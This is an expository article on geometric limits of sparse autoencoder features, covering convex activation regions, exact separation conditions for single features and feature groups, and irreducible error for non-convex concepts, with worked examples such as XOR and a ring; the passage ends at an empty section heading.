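# Geometric limits on representing concepts with sparse autoencoder features

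## Sparse autoencoders, features and concepts as regions

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that researchers train to break the internal activity of a larger network into parts a person can name. When a language model processes a word, or a vision model processes a patch of an image, each layer produces a list of numbers called an activation vector. A list of 768 numbers is a point in a 768-dimensional space. The SAE reconstructs this vector as a sum of a few entries from a large dictionary. These entries are called features, and researchers hope that each one represents something recognisable, such as a topic or a kind of object.

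Researchers use sparse autoencoders because a network's individual neurons are often hard to interpret. In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) describe one neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. They trained autoencoders with 512 to 131,072 features on 8 billion activation vectors from that model's 512-neuron layer, and argued that the typical feature is interpretable.

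### The equations, with numbers

The ReLU autoencoder takes its name from the function that keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. Feature $i$ computes a score from the activation vector $x$ and passes it through that function:

$$z_i = w_i\cdot x + b_i, \qquad a_i = \max(z_i,\,0).$$

Here $w_i$ is the feature's encoder direction, a list of numbers as long as $x$. The dot product multiplies matching entries and adds them up, so the score grows as $x$ moves further along $w_i$. The bias $b_i$ is a single number that shifts the score up or down; with a negative bias, $x$ has to go some distance along $w_i$ before the score turns positive. The result $a_i$ is the feature's activation, and the feature is active when $a_i$ is above zero. A decoder then rebuilds the vector:

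$$\hat x = c + \sum_i a_i\, d_i.$$

Each active feature adds its decoder direction $d_i$, scaled by its activation, to a fixed offset $c$. Training looks for directions and biases that make the following loss small on average:

$$\lVert x-\hat x\rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_i a_i.$$

The first term is the squared distance between the vector and its reconstruction. The second is the L1 penalty, a constant $\lambda$ times the sum of all activations. Raising $\lambda$ tends to lower L0, the average number of features active on an input. Many implementations subtract a fixed vector from $x$ before encoding, which changes only the value of $b_i$.

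For example, suppose a two-dimensional activation space has three features and the activation vector is (3, 2). The numbers are chosen to be easy to draw rather than realistic.

| Feature | Encoder direction | Bias | Decoder direction | Score | Activation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 0) | −0.5 | (1, 0) | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| 2 | (0, 1) | −0.5 | (0, 1) | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| 3 | (−1, −1) | 4 | (−0.7, −0.7) | −1 | 0 |

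Features 1 and 2 are active and feature 3 is inactive. With the offset $c$ at zero, the reconstruction is (2.5, 1.5), which is off by 0.5 in each coordinate, so the squared error is 0.5. If $\lambda$ is 0.1, the activations add a penalty of 0.4, and the loss is 0.9. Turning off feature 2 would reduce the penalty by 0.15 but raise the squared error from 0.5 to 4.25. Training balances error against penalty across the whole dataset.

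### Flat boundaries and convex regions

The activation region of a feature is the set of all activation vectors on which it is active. Feature 1 is active when the first coordinate exceeds 0.5, so its region is everything to the right of a vertical line. Feature 3 is active when the two coordinates sum to less than 4, so its region is also one side of a straight line. In more dimensions the line becomes a flat sheet (a hyperplane), and the region on one side of it is a half-space. The encoder direction sets the tilt of the hyperplane and the bias sets its position; with a bias of zero it passes through the origin. The decoder does not affect the region.

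The choice of zero as the cut-off also matters little. Counting a feature as active only above 2, for example, shifts the boundary without bending it.

Half-spaces are convex: they contain the whole straight segment between any two of their points. The proof takes one line. Let $u$ and $v$ be two points on which a feature is active, and let $p$ lie on the segment between them, a fraction $t$ of the way from $u$ to $v$. Then

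$$w\cdot p+b=(1-t)(w\cdot u+b)+t(w\cdot v+b).$$

Both brackets are positive, and the weights $1-t$ and $t$ are nonnegative and sum to one, so the score at $p$ is also positive.

A feature group is a chosen set of features that someone reads as a conjunction, so the group applies where all of its members are active. Its region is the overlap of their half-spaces. This region is convex however many features the group has, because the segment between any two points in the overlap lies in every one of the half-spaces, and so in the overlap as well. A single feature's half-space is unbounded, but the three features in the example together define a triangle with corners at (0.5, 0.5), (3.5, 0.5) and (0.5, 3.5). The point (1, 1) is inside the triangle, and (3, 2) is outside because feature 3 is inactive there.

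Using silent features as well does not remove the restriction, because the points on which a ReLU feature is silent also form a half-space, on the other side of the same boundary. Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues (2025) point out in *Projecting Assumptions* that every complete pattern of active and silent features across a dictionary picks out a convex region with flat faces. Reading features as alternatives does avoid the restriction. In the example, "feature 1 or feature 2" covers an L-shaped area, which is not convex. A different activation rule can also avoid it, such as Top-K, which keeps only the $k$ highest scores on each input.

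### A concept as a direction, a concept as a set

Much of the writing on autoencoders describes directions rather than regions. It draws on the linear representation hypothesis, which holds that a network represents each property of its input as a direction in activation space. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) defines this in the form that later work adopted, where the activation vector is the sum of the directions for all the properties present, each scaled by how strongly that property is present. The standard example comes from word vectors, where "king" minus "man" plus "woman" lands close to "queen". *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) describes a "Golden Gate Bridge" direction. The further an activation vector extends along it, the more central the bridge is in the model's representation of the input.

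How much of a network works this way is open to dispute. In *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026) distinguish a strong reading of the hypothesis, that all features networks use are directions, from a weak one, that some are. They list counterexamples to the strong reading and reasonably object that the weak one is very hard to falsify.

A more basic difficulty for the geometry of autoencoders is that a direction alone does not determine which inputs fall under a concept. For example, the direction (1, 0) from the table picks out the point (1, 0) with a bias of −0.5 but not with a bias of −2.5. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation*, therefore define a concept as a set of data points, the activation vectors of the inputs to which a human label applies. Philosophers call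 such a set the extension of a term. On this view, "dog" is the set of points that dog pictures produce in the layer under study, and a feature has learned "dog" if it picks out exactly those points.

The definition matches what people who label features already do. The usual routine is to sample activation vectors, train an autoencoder on them and then interpret the features with an automated method. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues, 2023) set out this routine early on. The interpreter, whether a person or a language model, typically reads the inputs on which a feature is most active and looks for what they share. Nobody gets the label from the 768 coordinates of the feature's direction. Labels are also checked against examples. Bricken and colleagues' first criterion for a good decomposition is that one can describe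 which data points activate each feature, and that the description makes sense on a diverse dataset. They also ask that the feature's effects on later layers agree with the description, so they require more of a feature than the set of activating inputs that gives it its label.

This routine labels a feature by its most strongly activating inputs, which lie far from the boundary of the half-space. But most of the region may lie much nearer the boundary, where the feature is only weakly active, and the label can be wrong there without anyone noticing.

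Treating concepts as sets makes such mismatches measurable, commonly with F1, the harmonic mean of precision (the share of activating inputs that belong to the concept) and recall (the share of the concept's inputs that activate the feature). An F1 of 1 means that the feature's region and the concept contain the same inputs in the data. If a concept has 100 examples and a feature is active on 80 of them and on 120 other inputs, precision is 0.4, recall is 0.8 and F1 is about 0.53.

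A concept defined as a region depends on who drew up the label and which data they used. Concepts defined as directions also depend on how they are labelled. Lee and colleagues describe a network trained on the board game Othello. Simple linear classifiers predicted the colour of a piece, black or white, from the network's activations with only 62 to 75% accuracy. When researchers kept the same network and changed only the labels, from black or white to "mine" or "yours", accuracy rose to 99% at one layer.

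### Superposition, splitting and absorption

In superposition, a network uses more feature directions than it has dimensions, so the directions overlap. Elhage and colleagues studied toy networks that represent five properties in two dimensions. If the properties are common, the network represents the two most important at right angles and drops the rest. If they are rare enough, it represents all five, with their directions arranged like the corners of a pentagon. Neighbouring directions are then 72 degrees apart, so a property present at strength 1 also registers at about 0.31 along its neighbour's direction. Superposition is the usual explanation for neurons that respond to unrelated things, and it is why sparse autoencoder dictionaries contain so many features.

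In feature splitting, several narrower features in a larger autoencoder replace one broad feature in a small one. Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024), in *A is for Absorption*, give the example of "math" splitting into features such as "algebra" and "geometry". The broad feature's region is roughly the union of the narrower features' regions, which barely overlap.

Feature absorption occurs when a general feature fails to fire on some of its own examples and a more specific feature fires instead. Chanin and colleagues found a feature that fired on nearly every word they tested beginning with S, but not on "short", which had its own feature. They attribute this to the sparsity penalty, which is lower if the "short" feature also encodes that the word starts with S, because one feature is then active instead of two. The general feature's region therefore excludes some examples that its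 label covers.

### The question

If every conjunction of ReLU features is convex, which concepts are out of reach?

Suppose a concept has examples at (1, 1) and (3, 3), and an input that does not belong to the concept sits at (2, 2). Any ReLU feature's score at (2, 2) is the average of its scores at the other two points. A feature that is active on both examples is therefore also active at (2, 2), and adding more such features does not exclude that input. More generally, a group that is active on every example of a concept is active on the examples' entire convex hull, the smallest convex set that contains them all (in the plane, the area inside a rubber band stretched around them). If the examples form a ring around a second concept, no group can cover the ring and leave out the middle. If the middle is empty, the group still covers it but misclassifies nothing in the data.

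Two works brought this question to sparse autoencoders. Hindupur and colleagues argued that each type of autoencoder has a built-in assumption about the shape of concepts. For ReLU features, the assumption is that a flat boundary can separate each concept from the others. Their plain-language summary, *What Data Assumptions Come With Your SAE?* (Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues, 2025), overstates the consequence by claiming that for a concept that doesn't fit the assumption, "the latent unit will never activate for it". A ReLU feature can be active on every point of a ring, but it is then also active on what the ring surrounds. Zhang and colleagues, in a June 2026 paper that they have since revised, extended the question from single features to groups, which they call "units". They derived exact conditions under which some group of ReLU features can separate a concept from the rest of the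 data, but did not address whether training would find that group.

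## What one feature or a group of features can separate

Let $C$ be the set of activation vectors that belong to a concept, and $D$ all the other activation vectors in the data. One ReLU feature separates the concept if its direction $w$ and bias $b$ satisfy

$$w\cdot x+b>0\ \text{ for every } x \text{ in } C,\qquad w\cdot y+b\le 0\ \text{ for every } y \text{ in } D.$$

For a group, the revised text of Zhang and colleagues requires every point of $C$ to activate all the features in the group and every point of $D$ to leave at least one of them inactive. If every point of $D$ instead had to leave all of them inactive, each feature would separate the concept by itself, and a group could never do better than one of its members.

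Four points at the corners of a square are enough to show the difference. Let $C$ contain (0, 0) and (1, 1), and let $D$ contain (0, 1) and (1, 0). This is the XOR pattern, short for "exclusive or", because $D$ has the points where exactly one coordinate is 1. No single feature separates $C$ from $D$. For any direction $w=(w_1,w_2)$ and any bias $b$, the scores at opposite corners have the same sum:

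$$\underbrace{b}_{(0,0)}+\underbrace{(w_1+w_2+b)}_{(1,1)}=\underbrace{(w_2+b)}_{(0,1)}+\underbrace{(w_1+b)}_{(1,0)}.$$

If the feature is active on both points of $C$, the left side is positive. Then at least one score on the right is positive, so the feature is active on a point of $D$.

Two features together can separate what a single feature cannot. Feature A has direction (1, −1), feature B has direction (−1, 1), and both have a bias of 0.5.

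| Point | Set | Score of A | Score of B | Both active? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | $C$ | 0.5 | 0.5 | yes |
| (1, 1) | $C$ | 0.5 | 0.5 | yes |
| (0, 1) | $D$ | −0.5 | 1.5 | no |
| (1, 0) | $D$ | 1.5 | −0.5 | no |
| (0.5, 0.5) | neither yet | 0.5 | 0.5 | yes |

The group's region is the diagonal band of points whose coordinates differ by less than 0.5. It contains $C$ and excludes $D$. But suppose the data also include an input at (0.5, 0.5) that does not belong to the concept. That point lies halfway between the two examples of $C$, so no group of any size can exclude it while containing $C$.

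### One feature

Zhang and colleagues prove that one ReLU feature separates $C$ from $D$ exactly when

$$\mathrm{Conv}(C)\cap\overline{\mathrm{Conv}(D)}=\varnothing .$$

Conv stands for the convex hull. The bar stands for the closure, which is the set plus every point it comes arbitrarily close to. The hull of finitely many data points is already closed, so in that case the bar changes nothing and the condition is that the two hulls do not meet. The theorem assumes that $C$ is closed and bounded and that $D$ is bounded, which is true of any finite dataset.

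To prove one direction, suppose a feature separates $C$ from $D$. By averaging, its score is positive on the whole hull of $C$ and at most zero on the hull of $D$. Because the score is continuous, it is also at most zero at every limit point of the hull of $D$. The hull of $C$ therefore shares no point with the hull of $D$ or its limit points. In the XOR example, the hulls are the two diagonals of the square, which cross at (0.5, 0.5), so no single feature can separate the two sets.

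For the other direction, suppose that the hulls do not meet. The proof then constructs a feature. Take the closest pair of points, $u$ in the hull of $C$ and $v$ in the closed hull of $D$. A closest pair exists because both sets are closed and bounded, and the distance $\delta$ between the two points is greater than zero because the sets do not meet. Let the feature's direction be $w=u-v$, and put the boundary halfway between $u$ and $v$, at right angles to the line that joins them. The score is then

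$$s(x)=w\cdot x-\tfrac12\,(w\cdot u+w\cdot v),$$

which equals $\tfrac12\delta^2$ at $u$ and $-\tfrac12\delta^2$ at $v$.

It remains to check that no other point is on the wrong side. Suppose some point $p$ in the hull of $C$ had a lower score than $u$. The hull is convex, so it contains the whole segment from $u$ to $p$. After a move of a fraction $t$ along that segment, the squared distance to $v$ is

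$$\delta^2+2t\,w\cdot(p-u)+t^2\lVert p-u\rVert^2 .$$

The middle term is negative, because $p$ has a lower score than $u$, and for small $t$ it outweighs the last term. A short step from $u$ towards $p$ would therefore reach a point of the hull that is closer to $v$ than $u$ is, which contradicts the choice of $u$ and $v$ as the closest pair. So every point of $C$ has a score of at least $\tfrac12\delta^2$. The same argument with the two hulls exchanged shows that every point of $D$ has a score of at most $-\tfrac12\delta^2$.

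The geometry is much older than sparse autoencoders. *On the Separability of Stochastic Geometric Objects, with Applications* (2016) uses the same midpoint boundary and completes the proof with a triangle argument. If the boundary failed to separate the hulls, one of them, say that of $C$, would contain a point $r$ on the boundary. In the triangle with corners $u$, $v$ and $r$, the angle at $u$ is less than 90 degrees, so some point on the side from $u$ to $r$ is closer to $v$ than $u$ is. Zhang and colleagues give a direct proof because the standard separation theorem does not quite match the definition of a ReLU feature, whose score must be strictly positive on $C$ but may be zero on $D$.

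If (1, 0) is removed from the XOR example, $D$ contains only (0, 1). The hull of $C$ is the segment from (0, 0) to (1, 1), and its nearest point to (0, 1) is (0.5, 0.5). The direction $w$ is therefore (0.5, −0.5), the boundary passes through the midpoint (0.25, 0.75), and the score is $0.5x_1-0.5x_2+0.25$. This is half the score of feature A, so the boundary is the same. The score is 0.25 on both points of $C$ and −0.25 at (0, 1). If (1, 0) is put back in $D$, both hulls contain (0.5, 0.5), so the closest distance is zero and $w$ is the zero vector, which defines no boundary.

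The one-feature condition is symmetric in $C$ and $D$. Reversing the signs of $w$ and $b$ in the constructed feature gives one that is active on $D$ and inactive on $C$. So whether one feature can pick out "dog" depends as much on the shape of the set of everything that is not a dog as on the shape of the set of dogs. Because the non-dog set is so varied, its hull is likely to be large. Zhang and colleagues call single-feature separation "highly demanding" and expect it to be rare in language models, where they think concepts may be twisted around one another. Their experiments use only two-dimensional synthetic data, so this expectation is a conjecture.

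### A group of features

For groups, the condition is weaker. Some finite group of ReLU features separates $C$ from $D$ exactly when

$$\mathrm{Conv}(C)\cap\overline{D}=\varnothing .$$

Only $D$ itself now matters, not its hull. The two hulls may cross, as in the XOR example, as long as every point of $D$ is at least some fixed positive distance from the hull of $C$.

The condition is necessary because a group active on all of $C$ is active on the entire hull of $C$. If a point of $D$ lies in that hull, the group is active on it. If $D$ only comes arbitrarily close to some point $p$ in the hull, the group is still active on some points of $D$. Every feature in the group has a strictly positive score at $p$, and there are finitely many features, so all their scores remain positive in some small ball around $p$, which contains points of $D$.

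Suppose $C$ is as before and $D$ consists of the points $(0.5-1/k,\ 0.5+1/k)$ for $k=2,3,4$ and so on. The sequence starts at (0, 1) and approaches (0.5, 0.5) without reaching it. One feature can exclude the first million points if its boundary is close enough to the diagonal, but no finite group of features can exclude them all. This cannot happen with a finite dataset, but it does when $C$ and $D$ are continuous regions that touch. On a number line, for example, no feature separates the interval from 0 to 1 from the rest of the interval from 0 to 2, although the mismatch can be as small as a single point.

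The condition is also sufficient. Each point $y$ of $D$ lies outside the hull of $C$, so the nearest-point construction gives a feature that is active on all of $C$ and off at $y$. If $D$ is finite, taking one such feature for each point of $D$ gives the required group and completes the proof. In the XOR example, the two features built this way have the same boundaries as A and B.

If $D$ is infinite, this procedure produces infinitely many features, but a group must be finite. To get a finite group, we first build such a feature for every point $y$ in the closure of $D$. Each feature has a negative score at its own point $y$, so it is off on an open half-space containing $y$. Together, these half-spaces cover the closure. The closure is closed and bounded in a finite-dimensional space, so it is compact, which means that any collection of open sets covering it includes finitely many that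 also cover it. We therefore keep only the features for finitely many half-spaces that cover the closure. At each point of $D$, at least one of these features is off, and all of them are active on $C$.

The compactness step shows that the group is finite but does not give its size. Together, the two theorems show that the smallest possible size is the smallest number of parts $D can be divided into such that the closed hull of each part is disjoint from the hull of $C$. Given such a division, one feature per part is enough, by the one-feature theorem. Given a group that works, assigning each point of $D$ to a feature that is off at that point produces such a division. The XOR example requires two parts, one for (0, 1) and one for (1, 0).

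The group condition is asymmetric. With (0.5, 0.5) added to $D$, no group separates $C$ from $D$, but a group does separate $D$ from $C$. The hull of the three points of $D$ is the line segment from (0, 1) to (1, 0), which contains neither (0, 0) nor (1, 1). Two features, one active when $x_1+x_2$ exceeds 0.5 and the other when it is below 1.5, can therefore separate $D$ from $C$, since both are active at every point of $D$ and only one is active at each point of $C$. Similarly, a single feature cannot isolate a concept surrounded by others, but a group can.

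### Several concepts at once

An autoencoder has to represent many concepts with the same dictionary. Suppose $n$ different concepts $C_1,\dots,C_n$ together cover all the data and may overlap. To use one feature per concept, the one-feature condition must hold for each concept against everything outside it. In that case $n$ features are enough. With fewer, two concepts would have to share a feature, and they would be identical because each would contain exactly the data points on which that feature is active.

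With groups, every concept in the family is separable exactly when

$$\mathrm{Conv}(C_i)\cap\overline{C_j\setminus C_i}=\varnothing\quad\text{for every pair } i\neq j,$$

where $C_j\setminus C_i$ means the points of $C_j$ that do not also belong to $C_i$. This follows directly from the group theorem. The points outside $C_i$ are the union of these leftover pieces, and a finite union comes arbitrarily close to a point only if one of its pieces does. So it is enough to check the concepts in pairs.

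The subtraction allows labels to overlap. A red car is both "red" and "car", so it can lie in both hulls without violating the condition. The condition rules out a red object other than a car inside the hull of the cars, or a car of another colour inside the hull of the red things. The same formula covers nested labels such as "dog" and "animal". Every dog is an animal, so the hull of the animals doesn't have to exclude any dogs.

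Overlapping convex concepts cannot be separated if they are solid regions, because the points just outside one region come arbitrarily close to it. Zhang and colleagues state that separation is impossible for overlapping convex concepts, but this need not hold for a finite sample. For example, suppose one concept consists of the points 0, 1 and 2 on a number line, and the other consists of 1, 2 and 3. A single feature active below 2.5 separates the first concept from the point 3, and a single feature active above 0.5 separates the second from the point 0.

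How many features does a whole family need? Zhang and colleagues give a bound of $n(n-1)$, but only under a stronger condition:

$$\mathrm{Conv}(C_i)\cap\overline{\mathrm{Conv}(C_j\setminus C_i)}=\varnothing\quad\text{for every pair } i\neq j.$$

Suppose that, for each ordered pair of concepts $(C_i, C_j)$, the convex hull of the part of $C_j$ outside $C_i$ does not intersect $C_i$. Then the one-feature theorem gives a feature that is active on all of $C_i$ and off on that part of $C_j$. With $n$ concepts, each concept gets a group of $n-1$ such features, one for each other concept. This makes $n(n-1)$ features in total, so ten concepts need at most 90.

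This pairwise condition is still easier to meet than the condition for one feature per concept. A small cluster in the middle of three others can meet it, because a straight line can divide the middle cluster from each neighbour separately. One feature cannot separate the middle cluster from all three neighbours at once, because the cluster lies inside the convex hull of the three.

Without the stronger condition the bound fails, and the revised text says that only finiteness holds in general. The XOR example is a counterexample. With $C$ and $D$ as the two concepts, the bound $n(n-1)$ is 2, but they need four features in total. Each concept needs a group of at least two features, and the groups cannot share the excluding features, because a feature that excludes a point of $D$ is off at that point and so cannot belong to a group for $D$.

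The number of features needed can exceed the number of concepts by any amount. Suppose the corners of a regular 20-sided polygon belong alternately to $C$ and $D$. (With four corners, this is XOR again.) Any line that cuts off two corners of $D$ also cuts off a corner of $C$ between them, so each feature in a group for $C$ can exclude only one corner of $D$. Each concept therefore needs ten features, and the two together need 20. The number of features needed grows in proportion to the number of corners.

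Sharing features between groups can also bring the total far below $n(n-1)$, and even below $n$. Suppose each corner of a ten-dimensional cube, with coordinates 0 or 1, is a separate concept, which makes 1,024 concepts. Giving each corner its own feature would take 1,024 features. Groups need only 20 features in total, because each coordinate needs one feature that is active above 0.5 and one that is active below it. Each corner then activates ten features, and no other corner activates the same ten. The drawback is that every input activates ten features instead of one.

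### Groups in a trained dictionary

The theorems allow any directions and biases, but training fixes both, so the practical question is whether some group of existing features separates the concept. Zhang and colleagues expect larger dictionaries to help because they offer more features to choose from.

The paper treats finding a group of features that separates $C$ from $D$ as a search problem, and the number of possible groups grows quickly. A dictionary of 64 features contains 4,426,165,368 different groups of eight. But a construction in the paper's appendix implies that exact separation with no limit on group size takes only one pass through the dictionary, to collect every feature that is active on all of $C$. Any group that separates $C$ can use only features from this collection, and adding more of them can only shrink the region where the whole group is active. If a point of $D$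 activates every feature in the collection, no group in the dictionary separates $C$. Otherwise, the whole collection does. The search is hard only when the group has to be small or when the aim is the best imperfect fit.

Features usually fit a concept imperfectly, and ranking them one by one can then select a poor group. In the XOR example, features A and B are each active on three of the four points, and no alternative is more selective, because a feature active on all of $C$ can exclude only one point of $D$. Neither looks like a detector for $C$ on its own. Zhang and colleagues found a similar case in one of their trained autoencoders. Their ranking left out a feature that was active on a large amount of unrelated data and chose one that looked more selective by itself. The resulting group missed the concept almost entirely, while a group of three that included the rejected feature did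 better.

The sparsity penalty also discourages groups. All members of a group must be active on every example of the concept, so a group of five requires at least five active features on each of those inputs, and the L1 penalty applies to all of them. Nothing in the loss rewards a feature for excluding another concept's points, which is all that feature B adds to feature A in the XOR group. Zhang and colleagues therefore limit a group's size to the autoencoder's L0. In their synthetic tests, groups did better than single features but did not always separate the concept.

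### Are ReLU autoencoders limited to linearly separable concepts?

Hindupur and colleagues attribute to ReLU autoencoders the assumption that concepts have flat boundaries, which they call linear separability. This assumption follows because each feature's region is a half-space and each feature is required to specialise in one concept. The one-feature theorem is the exact version of this claim, which is correct for features that researchers read one at a time. The claim does not extend to groups of features, since two ReLU features can separate each of the XOR concepts even though these concepts are not linearly separable.

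Their synthetic test data consist of six round clusters of points in two dimensions, each with a standard deviation of about 0.15. The clusters are spaced 60 degrees apart around the origin, with centres alternately at distance 1 and distance 3. Only the outer clusters are linearly separable, and the best single ReLU features scored much lower on an inner cluster than on an outer one.

Rotate the picture so that one inner cluster has its centre at (1, 0). The other two inner centres are then at about (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87), and the outer ones are at (−3, 0), (1.5, 2.6) and (1.5, −2.6). The three outer centres form a triangle with (1, 0) inside it, so any feature that is active at (1, 0) is also active at one of them. But three features are enough to isolate the cluster:

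- one active where $x_1$ is above 0.25, which excludes the other inner clusters and the outer cluster at (−3, 0);
- one active where $x_2$ is below 1.3, which excludes the cluster at (1.5, 2.6);
- one active where $x_2$ is above −1.3, which excludes the cluster at (1.5, −2.6).

Each boundary is at least five standard deviations from the centre of the inner cluster and from the centres of the clusters it excludes, so an error would be very unlikely with the 1,000 points per cluster that Hindupur and colleagues used for scoring. A ReLU dictionary with 128 features, the size they trained, could therefore separate the clusters. Their scores measure how well single features in those trained dictionaries did so.

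They also looked at all the features together by computing the cosine similarity between the lists of feature activations for pairs of data points. For the ReLU autoencoder, they found high similarity across three of the six concepts. This is evidence that the concepts share active features, but a group of features can still separate concepts that do. In the XOR example, features A and B have activations (0.5, 0.5) on both points of $C$, and (0, 1.5) and (1.5, 0) on the points of $D$. The cosine similarity between a point of $C$ and a point of $D$ is about 0.71, even though the conjunction of A and B separates the two sets perfectly.

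## How closely a group of features can fit a concept

A group of features that cannot separate a concept exactly may still come close. Zhang and colleagues measure how close with the symmetric difference between the concept $C$ and the group's region $\theta$. It consists of the points of $C$ that the group misses, together with the points outside $C$ on which the group is active. A weighting $\nu$ gives every part of activation space a share of a total weight of 1, and the error is the weight of the symmetric difference:

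$$e(C,\theta)=\nu(C\,\triangle\,\theta)=\nu(C\setminus\theta)+\nu(\theta\setminus C).$$

If the missed part of the concept weighs 0.03 and the wrongly included part weighs 0.02, the error is 0.05.

The weighting determines which mistakes count. If all the weight is on the data points, the error is the share of the data that the group misclassifies, and the region can extend into empty space without increasing the error. Zhang and colleagues reserve the word "approximation" for an error measured over the whole space, where the weighting may also include places with no data. For example, a group that covers a ring and its empty middle has a positive error if the weighting puts any weight on the middle. This matters to anyone who wants the group to stay inactive on unfamiliar inputs, since such an input may fall in that empty space.

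A weighting spread smoothly over the space gives zero weight to any finite set of points, because the points have no area or volume. An empty region therefore fits the set with zero error. The error is meaningful only if the concept is a solid region or the weighting includes the data points themselves. Zhang and colleagues suggest putting a share $\alpha$ of the weight on the data and the rest on probe points elsewhere. The error on the data is then at most the total error divided by $\alpha$. With half the weight on the data, a total error of 0.05 means the error on the data is at most 0.1.

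### When the error can approach zero

Groups of ReLU features can bring the error as close to zero as one likes exactly when some convex set $K$ satisfies

$$\nu(C\,\triangle\,K)=0 .$$

The concept must be convex except on a set of zero weight. The theorem holds for any weighting. When the weight is concentrated on finitely many data points, the theorem agrees with the earlier condition for groups, because a convex set containing the same data points as $C$ exists exactly when no other data point lies in the hull of $C$.

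The new condition is easier for solid regions to meet. No feature could separate the interval from 0 to 1 from the rest of the interval from 0 to 2, but the interval from 0 to 1 now meets the condition because the single point a feature gets wrong has zero weight under a uniform weighting. A solid disk also meets the condition. The region of a finite group has straight sides, so it can't be exactly a disk, but polygons with more and more sides come as close as required.

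The proof that the condition is sufficient starts with a convex set $K$ that agrees with $C$ up to zero weight, and a tolerance $\varepsilon$. If $K$ has zero weight, two features that are never active together are enough. Otherwise, $K$ may be unbounded or lack part of its boundary, so the proof first replaces it with a closed and bounded subset that leaves out less than $\varepsilon/2$ of the weight. The convex hull $Q$ of that subset is also closed and bounded, and it lies inside $K$.

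The next step is to surround $Q$ with flat boundaries. $Q$ fits inside a large box. For each $j$, the compactness argument for groups gives finitely many features that are active on all of $Q$ and that together exclude every point of the box at a distance of at least $1/j$ from $Q$. A few more features exclude everything outside the box. As $j$ grows, the region where all the features collected so far are active shrinks towards $Q$, and the weight of the part outside $Q$ falls towards zero. Once that weight is below $\varepsilon/2$, the total error is below $\varepsilon$.

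For the converse, suppose that groups with arbitrarily small error exist. Choose a sequence of them whose errors are below $1/2$, $1/4$, $1/8$ and so on. The errors from the $q$-th group onwards add up to less than $2^{1-q}$, which tends to 0 as $q$ grows. So, apart from a set of zero weight, only finitely many of the groups misclassify any given point. Let $K$ be the set of points that belong to every region in the sequence from some stage on. If two points are in $K$, then every region from some stage on contains both points and, because it is convex, the segment between them. $K$ is therefore convex, and it agrees with $C$ except on a set of zero weight.

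### Irreducible error

If a concept is not convex in this sense, some error remains no matter how many features the group has. The irreducible error is the smallest mismatch that convex regions can approach:

$$e_{\text{irr}}=\inf_{K\ \text{convex}}\nu(C\,\triangle\,K).$$

The construction above approximates any convex set with a finite group of ReLU features, so finite groups can get as close to this value as convex sets in general can.

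The irreducible error can be smaller than the weight of the gap between the concept and its convex hull. The error counts both missed points and wrongly included points, so a region that leaves out part of the concept can have a lower error than the hull. If the group had to cover the whole concept, the irreducible error would equal the weight of the gap.

A ring shows how large the difference can be. This example is elementary geometry and does not come from the paper. The weighting is uniform on a disk of radius 1, and the concept is the disk minus a round hole at its centre. A hole of radius 0.5 has a quarter of the disk's area, and a hole of radius 0.9 has 81% of it. The table compares three convex regions. The cap is the part of the disk beyond a straight line that just touches the hole.

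| Region | Error, hole of radius 0.5 | Error, hole of radius 0.9 | F1, hole of radius 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole disk | 0.25 | 0.81 | 0.32 |
| Empty region | 0.75 | 0.19 | 0 |
| Cap | 0.554 | 0.171 | 0.18 |

For the cap and a hole of radius 0.9, the cap's share of the disk is

$$\frac{\arccos(0.9)-0.9\sqrt{1-0.9^2}}{\pi}\approx 0.019 .$$

All of it is in the ring, so the error is $0.19-0.019$, or about 0.171. Each region in the table requires only one feature, because everything outside the disk has zero weight.

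With the smaller hole, the best convex region is the whole disk, so the irreducible error is 0.25, the weight of the hole. A convex region that leaves out the centre lies on one side of some line through the centre, so it misses at least half of the ring and has an error of at least 0.375. A convex region that contains the centre covers each ray from the centre up to some point and nothing beyond it. In a thin wedge around any ray, the hole has 25% of the weight and the ring has 75%. Covering the wedge out to the rim wrongly includes the hole's 25%, and stopping sooner gives at least as much error.

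With the larger hole, the gap weighs 0.81 but the irreducible error is at most 0.171. Moving the line inwards to a distance of 0.864 from the centre lowers the error slightly, to about 0.168, because the cap at first gains more of the ring than of the hole. All these regions describe the ring poorly, and the cap's error is low only because the ring weighs so little.

The same thing happens with any rare concept. The empty region has an error equal to the weight of the concept, so a concept that weighs 0.001 has an irreducible error of at most 0.001, whatever its shape. F1 corrects for this by dividing by the combined size of the concept and the region:

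$$F_1=1-\frac{e(C,\theta)}{\nu(C)+\nu(\theta)}.$$

A perfect fit is the same under both measures, but they can rank imperfect fits in opposite orders. With the larger hole, the whole disk has a higher F1 than the cap, although the disk's error is almost five times as large. A small irreducible error is therefore informative only when compared with the concept's weight. Zhang and colleagues saw a similar trade-off when they varied the share of the weight on unseen points. Once that share was high, the groups with the lowest error began to leave out some of the concept's own points.

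The weight of a hole also depends on the number of dimensions. Under a uniform weighting on a unit ball in $r$ dimensions, a hole of radius 0.9 has weight $0.9^r$, which is 0.81 in two dimensions, 0.35 in ten and about 0.00003 in a hundred. A hollow shell in a hundred dimensions is therefore almost convex under uniform weighting. The same shell can be far from convex under a weighting based on data, for example if another concept's examples lie in the hole.

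Estimating the irreducible error from samples is hard in high dimensions. *Sample-based high-dimensional convexity testing* (Chen, Freilich and colleagues, 2017) studies an easier task. An algorithm receives points drawn from a standard Gaussian distribution in $n$ dimensions, each labeled by whether it belongs to an unknown set, and must decide whether the set is convex or differs from every convex set on at least a fixed fraction of the distribution. The paper proves that the number of samples needed grows roughly like $2^{\sqrt n}$, or roughly like $2^n$ if the algorithm must never reject a convex set. These are worst-case figures, and a particular concept in a particular network may be far easier to test, but a general-purpose test is unlikely to work for a 768-dimensional layer.

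### How fast the error falls as features are added

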